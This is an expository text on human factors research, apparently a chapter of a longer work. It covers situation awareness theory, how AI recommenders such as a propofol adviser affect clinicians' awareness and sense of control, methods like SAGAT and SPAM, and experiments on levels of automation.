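The stages and levels of automation describe the machine's share of a task, but not what the person knows while the machine does its share. Mica Endsley has studied this question since the 1980s. In 1988 she defined situation awareness as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending "their meaning" and projecting "their status in the near future". Researchers cite this definition more than any other. Endsley built a full theory on it in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995).

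### Perception, comprehension and projection

Imagine a patient's blood pressure drops during bowel surgery. Perception is the anaesthetist noticing the relevant facts: the upper pressure reading has fallen from 120 to 85, the pulse has risen from 70 to 110, and blood is collecting in the suction bottle. Comprehension is working out what these facts mean together. Too high a dose of propofol could explain the low pressure, but the fast pulse and the blood suggest bleeding. Projection is working out what is likely to happen next. The pressure will probably keep falling until the surgeon stops the bleeding, and a drug that tightens the blood vessels will raise it for a while without replacing any blood.

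Endsley calls perception, comprehension and projection levels 1, 2 and 3 of situation awareness, which are unrelated to the levels of automation. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* uses her list of the errors that can occur at each level to classify hospital incidents. In perception, the data may be missing or hard to make out, or the clinician may fail to look at them, misread them or forget them. In comprehension, the clinician may have no suitable mental model of how the patient's body is behaving, use the wrong model, or rely too much on what is normally true. In projection, a typical mistake is to assume that the current trend will continue.

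Jones and Endsley (1996) sorted aviation incident reports in the same way. They found that 76% of pilots' awareness errors began at perception, about 20% at comprehension and about 3% at projection. The most common error was failing to look at available information. The method may exaggerate the share of perception errors, since a pilot who never sees a reading cannot misinterpret it, and a missed altitude is easier to identify in a report than a poor forecast. Still, the result is a reason for caution about recommenders whose main safeguard is an elaborate explanation, because explaining why the software recommends less propofol is of little use to an anaesthetist who has not noticed the bleeding.

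### Attention, memory and goals

Endsley's theory attributes these failures to limits on attention and working memory. People can attend to only a few things at a time, and their working memory, which holds information while they use it, is small. The anaesthetist has to remember the recent readings, combine them, predict what comes next and choose what to do, all with the same limited capacity.

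Experience reduces the load through *mental models*, which are a person's lasting knowledge of how a kind of system works. An experienced anaesthetist uses her mental model of blood loss to recognise the pattern without reasoning through every step, and to help decide where to look next. She also uses it to fill gaps with assumptions about what is usual, which saves effort but can mislead her when a patient is unusual. The model helps her build her situation awareness, which is her picture of this patient at this moment.

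An anaesthetist's goals determine which information she looks for. While she is trying to keep the patient at a steady depth of anaesthesia, she watches the index of brain activity. When the pressure alarm sounds, she may switch to the goal of keeping blood flowing to the organs and look at the pulse and the suction bottle. In Endsley's theory, goals must direct attention and signals must be able to change goals, because a person who only pursued her current goal would miss surprises, and one who reacted to every signal would never finish anything. The levels of situation awareness are therefore not a strict sequence, and an anaesthetist may look into the suction bottle because she already suspects bleeding.

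Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it, the decision and the result. An anaesthetist may know that the patient is bleeding and still choose the wrong drug, or misunderstand the problem and happen to choose the right one. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) also stresses the distinction between awareness and choice. Awareness tends to go with better results. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. But the link is probabilistic, so a hospital can't infer from a patient's recovery that the anaesthetist understood what was happening or would have recognised bad advice.

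### Three ways automation lowers awareness

Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed in 1995 that automation puts people out of the loop in three ways. The most familiar is poorer monitoring, caused by complacency and the lapses of vigilance that Bainbridge described.

Automation can also reduce situation awareness by making processing passive. An anaesthetist who sets the dose herself has to combine the pressure, the pulse and the progress of the operation. If software proposes the dose, she can look at the same readings without combining them. Telling her to watch the screen more closely may not help much, because she could recite every number without having asked herself why the pressure was falling.

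Automation can also remove feedback or change its form. An anaesthetist who hangs each bag of fluid by hand has a strong hint by the fourth bag that the patient is losing blood. A pump that delivers many small doses automatically may record the same total, but she loses the hint if the total appears only on a secondary screen. Designers can fix this more easily than the other two problems, by putting the total on the main display. Passive processing is harder to fix because people often buy the machine to combine information for them.

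People who realise that they have lost track of a situation usually become cautious and look for more information. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that automation also undermines this defence, because people are poor judges of their own awareness. She cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. These answers need not contradict each other. Endsley suggests that a driver with free attention may sometimes look around more and at other times let her mind wander, so her awareness becomes more variable. This is dangerous because she can't tell which state she is in when she has to take over.

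### What a recommendation does to awareness

The three routes apply to automation in general. A recommendation also adds to the situation, and it affects each level of awareness differently. Suppose a propofol adviser reads the bleeding patient's brain activity index and blood pressure and recommends a lower rate.

At the level of perception, the recommendation directs the anaesthetist's attention to the index and the pump. This helps if the patient has had too much propofol, because the anaesthetist might have been busy with something else and missed the falling index. But attention is limited, so she may then fail to check the suction bottle on the other side of the table.

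At the level of comprehension, the advice to lower the rate implies that the anaesthesia is too deep. The anaesthetist may accept that interpretation without forming her own. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* describes how people anchor on a recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which tends to produce confirmation bias. After seeing the advice, she asks whether the patient has had too much propofol, when she might otherwise have asked why the pressure was falling. A low reading on the index seems to answer the narrower question, so she stops looking for other causes.

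Lowering the rate may even be reasonable while a patient is bleeding. The pressure might recover a little, and the anaesthetist and anyone who later read the record could conclude that the advice had been right. She would have made an acceptable choice about the drug but missed the bleeding, which was the main danger to the patient. A test that only compares doses would not detect that she had missed it.

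At the level of projection, a recommender often shows only the expected results of its own proposal. The screen might display the expected brain activity at the lower rate, but not the pressure ten minutes from now if she changes nothing, or if she gives fluid and tells the surgeon. To reject the advice sensibly, she has to make those forecasts herself in little time. The display makes the recommended option look better understood than the others.

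Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, apply Endsley's levels to explanations of AI systems. In their scheme, an explanation can cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or what would have to change for a different output. This is a useful way to sort explanations, but, as they acknowledge, knowledge of the software is only part of situation awareness. At the level of projection, for example, an anaesthetist could know from an excellent explanation that the system's advice would change if the index were above 60, yet not foresee that the patient's pressure will keep falling at any rate of propofol.

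A good recommendation can also increase awareness, by revealing a slow trend that a busy clinician would have overlooked or by leaving her time to examine the patient. The theory predicts where harm might occur, but only experiments can measure how much there is.

### Awareness of the task, the AI system and the team

When Endsley developed her theory, the situation was mostly the aircraft and the sky around it. A person who works with an AI system also has to keep track of that system. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley therefore distinguishes awareness of the task, of the AI agent and of the teamwork between the person and the agent. Each can involve perception, comprehension and projection. The table applies these distinctions to the bleeding patient and assumes that the adviser has no information about blood loss.

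| | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | The pressure is falling and the pulse is rising | The patient is bleeding | The pressure will keep falling until the bleeding stops |
| **AI system** | The adviser recommends less propofol | It has no data on blood loss | It will go on recommending less propofol |
| **Team** | The surgeon has not mentioned the bleeding | The surgeon may not know that the pressure is low | Nobody will act on the bleeding unless the anaesthetist speaks up |

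Recommenders add more to what a person must know in the middle row than in any other. The National Academies committee's list includes whether the underlying data are valid, how confident the system is, whether it can do the task at hand, and what it will do next.

Some of this knowledge is stable and belongs to the anaesthetist's mental model of the adviser, such as the fact that it can't detect blood loss, while some changes from minute to minute, such as the quality of a sensor's signal. Endsley proposes explanations to support the mental model and transparency to show the current state. Machine learning makes the mental model harder to acquire because even the developers may not know which features of a case their system relies on. An update can also make a correct mental model wrong. If a new version takes blood loss into account, an anaesthetist who learned on the old one may override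 good advice.

For teams, the committee uses two of Endsley's terms. *Team* situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. *Shared* situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. The surgeon and the anaesthetist don't need to know each other's work in detail, but both need to know about the bleeding. If only the surgeon knows, the team is not fully aware in Endsley's sense.

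The committee also considers the machine's awareness. A recommender might track how busy the anaesthetist is, or recognise that a patient is unlike those in its training data and warn her. The committee calls the second ability AI self-awareness, without implying consciousness, and treats the value of both abilities as an open research question. Such a warning could help a great deal with unfamiliar cases, provided the system recognised them. In the example, however, nothing would trigger one, because the adviser's inputs look normal and it has no sensor for the bottle that holds the decisive evidence.

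### Is situation awareness a real explanation?

John Flach raised the best-known objection in 1995, in the same issue of *Human Factors* as Endsley's theory. He warned that explanations based on situation awareness can become circular. For example, an investigator might say that a pilot flew into a hill because he had lost situation awareness, then cite the crash as evidence that he had lost it. Flach accepted the term as a name for something that needs explaining, but not as a cause.

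Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), criticizing "folk models", familiar labels that pass for scientific explanations. They argue that researchers who explain an error by complacency or lost awareness replace one broad term with another, when they should break it down into something more specific. Such labels are hard to refute, and people soon apply them to all sorts of situations.

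In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, because there is usually a "ground truth" to compare it with. If an experimenter pauses a simulated flight and asks the pilot for the aircraft's altitude, the answer is right or wrong regardless of what happens to the flight afterwards. A pilot may therefore have good awareness and perform poorly, or the reverse, which would be impossible if awareness and performance were the same by definition.

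This answers Flach's objection for experiments, but not for crash investigations, where no such measurement is available. Unless recordings show what the pilot looked at or said, "he lost situation awareness" adds nothing to the statement that he did not avoid the hill. The number of experiments is also a weaker defence than it seems, since researchers can gather plenty of data with a poorly chosen concept. A better defence against Dekker and Hollnagel is that parts of the theory could be shown to be false. For instance, it implies that people who passively accept a machine's decisions will understand a situation less well than people who decide for themselves, even if both groups look at the same data.

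Endsley's *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) reviews the criticisms and concludes that they rest on misunderstandings of her model. Wickens largely agreed with her. She has a good case against critics who describe her three levels as a fixed sequence, but careless use of the term "situation awareness" in accident reports is a real problem even if her theory does not encourage it. Flach did not withdraw his deeper doubts. His commentary *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015) contrasts two kinds of account. One concentrates on structures in the mind, and so tends to treat mind and world as separate systems. The other treats the mind as a means of adapting to the demands of situations.

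### Whose awareness?

Neville Stanton and colleagues questioned in 2006 whether awareness belongs only to individuals. They defined it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which people may hold and devices may capture. On this view, the pump's record of fluid, the surgeon's sight of the wound and the anaesthetist's reading of the pulse all form part of the operating theatre's awareness. *State-of-Science* (2017), a later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applies the idea to Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the automatic systems lacked that information and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected or that the aircraft had stalled. An analysis confined to the pilots' minds would leave out the earlier loss of airspeed information in the automatic systems.

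Endsley replies that a display can be a source of awareness but has none itself. An anaesthetist is unaware of the total amount of fluid if she has not read the screen that shows it. The dispute is partly about words, and newer work has not settled it. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, for example, describes machines as increasingly showing situation awareness of their own.

Stanton and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the model to suit the problem. A hospital that wants fewer missed bleeds should study the whole operating theatre, including who tells whom and which alarms reach which person. But to find out whether the anaesthetist is in a position to judge a decision-support system's recommendation, the hospital has to study what she herself knows, because information elsewhere in the theatre helps her only if it reaches her in time.

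The review by Stanton and colleagues also raises a problem for the idea of ground truth. Experts often have a simpler picture of a situation than novices because they group details into patterns and ignore the rest. An anaesthetist who can't state the exact pulse may still know that it is too fast for a patient who is only deeply asleep. Anyone judging her awareness should therefore ask about facts that would change the decision, rather than expect her to recall every reading on the monitor.

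### Slow decisions

Endsley's theory concerns dynamic systems, and "the near future" in her definition fits a falling blood pressure better than a thirty-year mortgage. But lenders and courts also use recommenders. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2022) lists loan eligibility alongside medical diagnosis and aviation mission planning as examples of decisions people make with AI advice. Sanneman and Shah extend the framework to any complex task for which people need information, including work with software that only classifies cases.

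The three levels also apply to decisions such as lending. A loan officer has to notice that an applicant's income fell last year, understand that parental leave caused the drop, and project whether the applicant will be able to repay. A recommendation to refuse can interfere at each level. It may draw attention to the income figure, lead the officer to think the applicant is unreliable, and include no forecast of what would happen with a smaller loan.

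The account of attention and memory matters less. The file does not change while the officer reads it, and she can take notes, reread a page or telephone the applicant. If she has twenty minutes, a gap in her knowledge is more likely to come from missing documents or lack of interest than from an overloaded memory. But if her employer gives her sixty files a day, she has to ration her attention much as a pilot does, and the whole queue becomes the situation she needs to follow. She might understand each file well and still miss that the software has begun to refuse nearly everyone from one district.

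Feedback is a greater problem when the results of a decision take a long time to appear. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds to a dose, but a loan officer may have changed jobs before a borrower defaults, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This makes it hard for loan officers to build an accurate mental model of either borrowers or the recommender. A bank can partly compensate by showing officers how their earlier loans turned out.

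Sentencing is an even harder case for the model because the judge must do more than get the facts right. She can know the defendant's record, understand the circumstances of the crime and have a realistic view of the risk of another offence, but she must still decide how much punishment the defendant deserves. There is no ground truth against which a researcher could score that decision. Endsley's distinction between awareness and decision helps here because a researcher can still test the judge's awareness, such as whether she knew that a risk score omitted the defendant's recent treatment for addiction. That test would not show whether she gave the treatment its proper weight.

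## How awareness and the sense of control are measured

Asking a judge what a risk score leaves out is a small test of situation awareness. A researcher who uses such tests to approve or reject a recommender needs a procedure that gives much the same result when others use it. Customers often require new equipment to maintain or improve its users' awareness, but *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) points out that testers have no standard way to measure it.

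### From goals to questions

Researchers usually derive their questions from a *goal-directed task analysis*. They interview experienced practitioners about their goals, divide each goal into subgoals, and list the decisions each subgoal requires. For every decision, they write down what a person must perceive, understand and predict to make it well.

One of an anaesthetist's goals is to keep enough blood flowing to the organs, and a subgoal is to maintain blood pressure. When the pressure falls, she has to decide how to respond. She needs to perceive the pressure, the pulse, the propofol rate and the blood loss, understand what is causing the fall, and project how each treatment will affect the pressure.

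The analysis deliberately ignores the equipment in use. If the researchers started from the data a propofol adviser uses, they would never ask about blood loss, and the adviser would pass a test that left out information it lacks. After making the list, they add what the anaesthetist needs to know about the adviser.

Turning the list into questions still takes judgement. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen systematic reviews, notes that the published instructions are mostly conceptual. Two teams could therefore write tests of different difficulty for the same job. The review urges researchers to publish the questions they used.

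### SAGAT, SPAM and SART

Endsley's technique is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant about the situation at that moment. The recommended procedure is to wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, ask ten to fifteen questions in no more than two minutes, and then resume. Each scenario should have at least two or three freezes, at random times three to six minutes apart. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's records or, for questions of interpretation, against the answers of experts who know the whole scenario.

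Because the timing is random, participants can't prepare, and they are tested in busy moments as well as quiet ones. Critics object that participants have to answer from memory, and that the questions can change what they think about. For example, an anaesthetist who has just had to estimate the blood in the suction bottle will probably look at it when the simulation resumes.

The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, leaves the simulation running and the screens on. A prompt asks whether the participant is ready for a question. When she accepts, the question appears, and the experimenter records whether she answers correctly and how quickly. The reasoning is that a person can be well aware of a fact without memorising it if she knows where to find it. Researchers also use the delay before she accepts to measure workload (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022, *Methods and Measures to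 Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*). But because she can put off the question until she is less busy, SPAM may miss the moments when her awareness is worst.

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, participants rate themselves after the task. The short version asks for three ratings from 1 to 7: how well they understood the situation (*U*), how much it demanded of their attention (*D*), and how much attention they had to supply (*S*). The score is

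*U* − (*D* − *S*).

Suppose one anaesthetist misses the bleeding and remembers the operation as uneventful. She rates her understanding 6, the demand 2 and her supply of attention 5, which gives 6 − (2 − 5) = 9. A colleague who notices the bleeding and struggles to control it gives ratings of 5, 7 and 6, and scores only 4. The formula lowers the awareness score when a situation is more demanding, and people can't lower their own ratings for something they never noticed.

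### A scored example

In a hypothetical trial of the propofol adviser, forty anaesthetists treat the simulated bleeding patient from the previous section, twenty without the adviser and twenty with it. The experimenter freezes the simulation just after the adviser recommends less propofol, or at the same moment for the group without it. The last two columns show how many in each group answer correctly. All the numbers are invented.

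| Level | Question | Correct answer | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the index of brain activity? | 38, give or take 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Perception | How has the pulse changed in the past five minutes? | It has risen | 15 | 17 |
| Perception | How much blood is in the suction bottle? | 600 to 900 ml | 16 | 12 |
| Comprehension | What is the main cause of the falling pressure? | Bleeding | 15 | 11 |
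| Comprehension | Does the adviser take blood loss into account? | No | – | 9 |
| Projection | If you change only the propofol, what will the pressure be doing in ten minutes? | Still falling | 14 | 12 |

Each group gets 70 out of 100 answers right on the five questions that both groups answer, so a single awareness score would show no difference between them. However, the group with the adviser scores higher on perception (78% against 68%) and lower on comprehension (55% against 75%) and projection (60% against 70%). The average for perception is also misleading, because the group with the adviser does better on the index and worse on the suction bottle. The recommended procedure is therefore to analyse SAGAT by level or by question.

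With groups this small, the difference between 15 and 11 correct answers could easily be due to chance, so a real trial would need more people or more freezes. The fifth question is useful even without a comparison, because if eleven of twenty users don't know that the adviser ignores blood loss, the designer has a specific fault to fix.

### How good the measures are

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM using 243 studies. Her main test was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference that theory predicted, for example between two displays or between experts and novices. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. SPAM also interfered with the task in 40% of the studies that checked for this, while SAGAT interfered in none.

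The 94% figure covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended. Across all 152 studies, it was 85.5%. Endsley also invented SAGAT, although many other researchers ran the studies she reviewed. Sensitivity also depends on the predictions being right, which is a more basic difficulty. Gary Reid pointed out in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, edited by Garland and Endsley (1995), that if a measure fails to show an expected difference, either the measure or the theory may be wrong.

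A good measure of awareness should probably vary with workload to some extent, though some critics fault SPAM for doing so. When people operated unmanned inspection vehicles in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

The evidence for self-ratings is much weaker. In 2020 Endsley compared them with SAGAT and SPAM across many studies, most of which found no significant correlation. According to Roth and colleagues, she concluded that self-ratings measure people's confidence in their awareness. Confidence is still worth measuring, because misplaced confidence keeps people from checking. But a survey in which doctors say a recommender keeps them well informed is poor evidence that it does.

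Ratings by other people have a different weakness, which is that they may reflect general ability rather than awareness. In the volume edited by Garland and Endsley, Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag report that they asked 238 F-15 pilots to rate their own awareness and that of their squadron colleagues. Supervisors' and peers' ratings correlated at about 0.9, while the pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with the others' at only 0.45 to 0.57. However, the peers' ratings of awareness also correlated at 0.98 with their ratings of general fighter-pilot ability.

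Expert observers can notice lapses that the other methods miss. Roth and colleagues describe army simulations in which observers saw participants overlook a target crossing a sensor's view, or a chat message that one of their own assets was under fire. Neither SPAM nor SART detected these lapses.

None of these methods suits real surgery, where nobody can freeze the operation and even SPAM's questions would be a distraction. Researchers are therefore looking for physical signs of awareness. Eye tracking shows whether the anaesthetist looked at the suction bottle, but not how she interpreted it. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 29 people and blood oxygen in the brains of 24, to test whether such signals could replace the freezes. These signals might reveal that a person is disengaged or surprised,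 but they could not show whether she thinks the patient is bleeding or too deeply asleep, which is what someone judging a recommender most needs to know.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* counts 38 tools and recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, but warns that evidence of its reliability is inconsistent. In one study of nursing students, agreement among the questions ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement may matter less here than in an intelligence test, since a person can know a patient's index of brain activity without knowing anything about the blood loss. Researchers also disagree about the awareness measure used in simulator studies of nuclear operators.

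### Awareness as a pass mark

Designers care about awareness largely because they expect it to improve decisions. Endsley's 2021 review seemed to support them strongly, reporting an average correlation of 0.46 between awareness and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. In 38 of the papers she reviewed, they found 241 correlations, of which this filter excluded 124. The average of all 241 was 0.29.

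Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated how easy that is. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, which was the median, a single test has a 41% chance of a significant result. The median paper reported three correlations. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

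1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

About four in five papers would therefore get full marks even though the relationship is modest. Similarly, the 47 supportive studies that the National Academies committee cited from Endsley's work are weak evidence because a count of studies doesn't show how strong the relationship is.

Even 0.29 may be too high, since 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving figures, typically because they were not significant. In a full meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers, Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors found an average of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive relationship. Awareness and performance therefore tend to go together, but not closely.

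A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26² ≈ 0.07). If a hospital tested a large group of anaesthetists and passed the half with the higher awareness scores, about 58% of those who passed would also be in the better half for performance, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Choosing at random would give 50%, and Endsley's correlation of 0.46 would give 65%.

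The figure is no more encouraging for a designer who wants to improve a display. If awareness causes good performance, she could expect a display that raised awareness by one standard deviation to raise performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But awareness may not cause good performance, because experienced people may be better at both.

For recommenders, though, an overall correlation probably understates how much awareness matters. When the advice is right, an anaesthetist who follows it does well whether or not she understands the patient, so her awareness matters mainly when the advice is wrong. If 98% of the advice is right, averaging over all cases will hide most of this benefit. A better test would include wrong recommendations and compare people's answers to the decisive questions with what they did next. In the invented trial, the researchers would check whether the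 twelve who had noticed the blood were the ones who told the surgeon.

This suggests that the designer has good reason to change the display if many people get a decisive question wrong, because people can't act on a fact they don't know. However, a high total score is not enough reason to approve the system.

### Intentional binding

The *sense of agency* is the experience of causing an outcome through one's own actions. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how responsible they felt, but their answers may reflect what they think they ought to feel. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, therefore distinguish these explicit reports from implicit measures, which are taken without mentioning control to participants.

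The most popular implicit measure of the sense of agency is *intentional binding*. People tend to judge the interval between a keypress and the tone that follows as shorter when they pressed the key deliberately than when their finger moved involuntarily. In some experiments, participants watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. In others, they estimate the interval directly. Researchers take a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

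Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure to study automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, the software always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work varied:

- The participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
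- The software chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
- The software chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The software did everything, and a light and a sound marked the moment when it engaged the heading.

A message appeared after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds and showed whether the conflict was resolved, and the participant estimated the delay. Each participant did nine trials under each arrangement and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

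With each step towards full automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings of causation. Both effects were large and statistically significant. The second and third arrangements roughly match levels 4 and 5 on the ten-level scale. The person has the same authority to refuse at both levels, but participants felt less in control when they only had to press the button.

The experiment was small, and some of its results could have other explanations. In the fully automatic condition participants pressed nothing, so the interval they judged began with a different event. People also tend to judge time as shorter when they are busy, and participants who had just chosen and entered a heading may still have been thinking about it. Berberian and colleagues correlated each participant's time estimates with their ratings and found an average correlation of −0.84, but each correlation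 was based on only four pairs of numbers. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would produce a similar figure.

The result also disappeared at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with earlier studies, which found binding at shorter intervals and less of it at longer ones. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data.

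Simpler experiments offer some support for the link between choice and binding. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, Barlas and Obhi (2013) gave participants one, three or seven buttons to choose from and found the strongest binding with seven. The drone study by Faas and colleagues used ratings and detected an effect of choice only when a single option was left. Binding and ratings may measure different things, or the drone study may have missed a small effect.

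### Feeling in control and being in control

The main dispute about binding is whether it involves intention. On one account, the brain links an action to its effect because the person meant to produce the effect. On a rival account, people have learned that causes and effects occur close together, so they judge any cause and its effect to be closer in time than they are, even if the cause is a machine. If the rival account is right, the participants in the flight task may have given longer estimates because it was less obvious to them that engaging the heading resolved the conflict. Their estimates would then reflect how they understood the chain of events rather than whether they felt in control of it.

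Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would not show whether a person is in control. That sense seems to draw on several cues, including whether she chose the action, whether the result was what she expected and how soon it followed. These cues can mislead her. If an anaesthetist accepts a recommended dose and the patient's blood pressure rises a moment later because the surgeon has clamped a vessel, she may feel that she raised it. A loan officer who refuses an applicant on her own judgement determines the outcome, but she may feel little control because she never sees the consequences.

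Binding experiments also cover intervals of at most a few seconds, but propofol takes longer than that to show its full effect, and the outcome of a loan takes years to emerge. In a test of the propofol adviser, researchers could measure binding between the press of "accept" and the pump's confirmation. This might help them improve the button, but they would learn little about the anaesthetist's control over the patient's treatment.

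Berberian and colleagues left open whether people who feel more in control also perform better. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues took up a version of this question in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, using two experiments to test whether telling operators what the system is about to do increases acceptance, the sense of control and performance together. Such messages could help operators spot mistakes in time, or merely make them more comfortable with whatever the system does. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to make the system sometimes announce a wrong action and see whether operators stop it.

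## Laboratory experiments that vary the stage and level of automation

Since about 1990, researchers have compared types and levels of automation in the laboratory by building machines that are sometimes wrong. Several groups of participants get the same task, but the machine does a different share of it for each group and fails at some point.

When automation fails, it may stop, so that people have to do its work by hand, or it may carry on with bad output. An anaesthetist whose propofol adviser goes blank knows she must set the rate herself, but if it recommends the wrong rate, she can find out only from the patient's condition. Experiments on these two kinds of failure have given somewhat different results, and wrong advice is the more serious worry with a system that makes recommendations.

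### When the automation stops

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested their account of the out-of-the-loop problem on a navigation task. Participants had help from an expert system, which is software that applies a specialist's rules. In five conditions, they decided unaided, received advice, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or had no say. Participants with low awareness took longer to decide after the expert system failed, and the amount of awareness lost depended largely on how much control participants had. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss. The result suggested that a middle level of automation might help people while keeping them alert.

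Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, looked for that middle level by testing all ten levels of their own taxonomy on thirty students. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for those that reached the deadline, and there were always too many to eliminate. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time, and in the other two the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

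Participants dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only to carry out their choices (levels 2 and 3). But at batch processing (level 3) and automated decision-making (level 8), where targets waited in a queue for the computer to process, participants took longer to regain control when the automation cut out and then dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to participants having concentrated on future targets and neglected the current ones.

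Contrary to the usual expectation, participants had better situation awareness when the computer selected the targets or shared in selecting them (levels 6, 8, 9 and 10) than when they selected targets themselves, with or without other help. The fuller report of the experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, adds that their workload was also lower. Kaber and Endsley think that selecting targets took up time participants could otherwise have spent watching the screen.

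This is believable for a screen full of moving boxes, where understanding meant knowing which boxes had priority and which were already done. It is less obviously true when a doctor has to work out a hidden cause in a single bleeding patient. Thirty participants are also few for comparing ten levels, and the groups differed on the comprehension questions but not on perception or projection. Still, automated decision-making was among the best levels for comprehension and among the worst for recovery after a failure, which suggests that people can understand a situation well and still be badly placed to take over.

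A later experiment compared three aids, each automating one more stage than the last. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the air breathable during the minute the repair took. One group of fourteen did this unaided. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third had an aid that also listed the actions to take, and a fourth had an aid that also carried out those actions once the student approved them.

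In normal operation, students with any of the aids identified nearly every fault, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Those whose aid also acted were fastest, at 21 seconds per fault compared with about 28 for the other two aided groups. The researchers took the aids away in the last forty-minute block. Thanks to practice, students whose aid had only diagnosed or recommended kept the oxygen in range considerably better than in the first block, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than in the first block. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak. It came from a comparison that pooled the other two aided groups, and the speed and accuracy of diagnosis showed no such loss.

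They also describe an earlier study with a similar simulator that suggested the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people coped better with a breakdown if their aid had been set to act by itself unless they vetoed it. These participants had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. But they had a fixed time in which to veto, and the other participants worked under different time pressure, so it is hard to say whether the veto itself helped.

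### When the advice is wrong

A status display describes the situation and leaves the response to the person, while a command display recommends a response. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared the two in a task where participants had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information did.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) extended the comparison with a simulated command-and-control task. Participants worked unaided, with automated information, or with one of three levels of decision support. Every form of help improved decisions when it was accurate, but inaccurate help made them less accurate than unaided decisions. According to Manzey and colleagues, accuracy fell most when the aid named a single best choice. Moving to such an aid is roughly the step from level 2 or 3 to level 4 on the ten-level scale.

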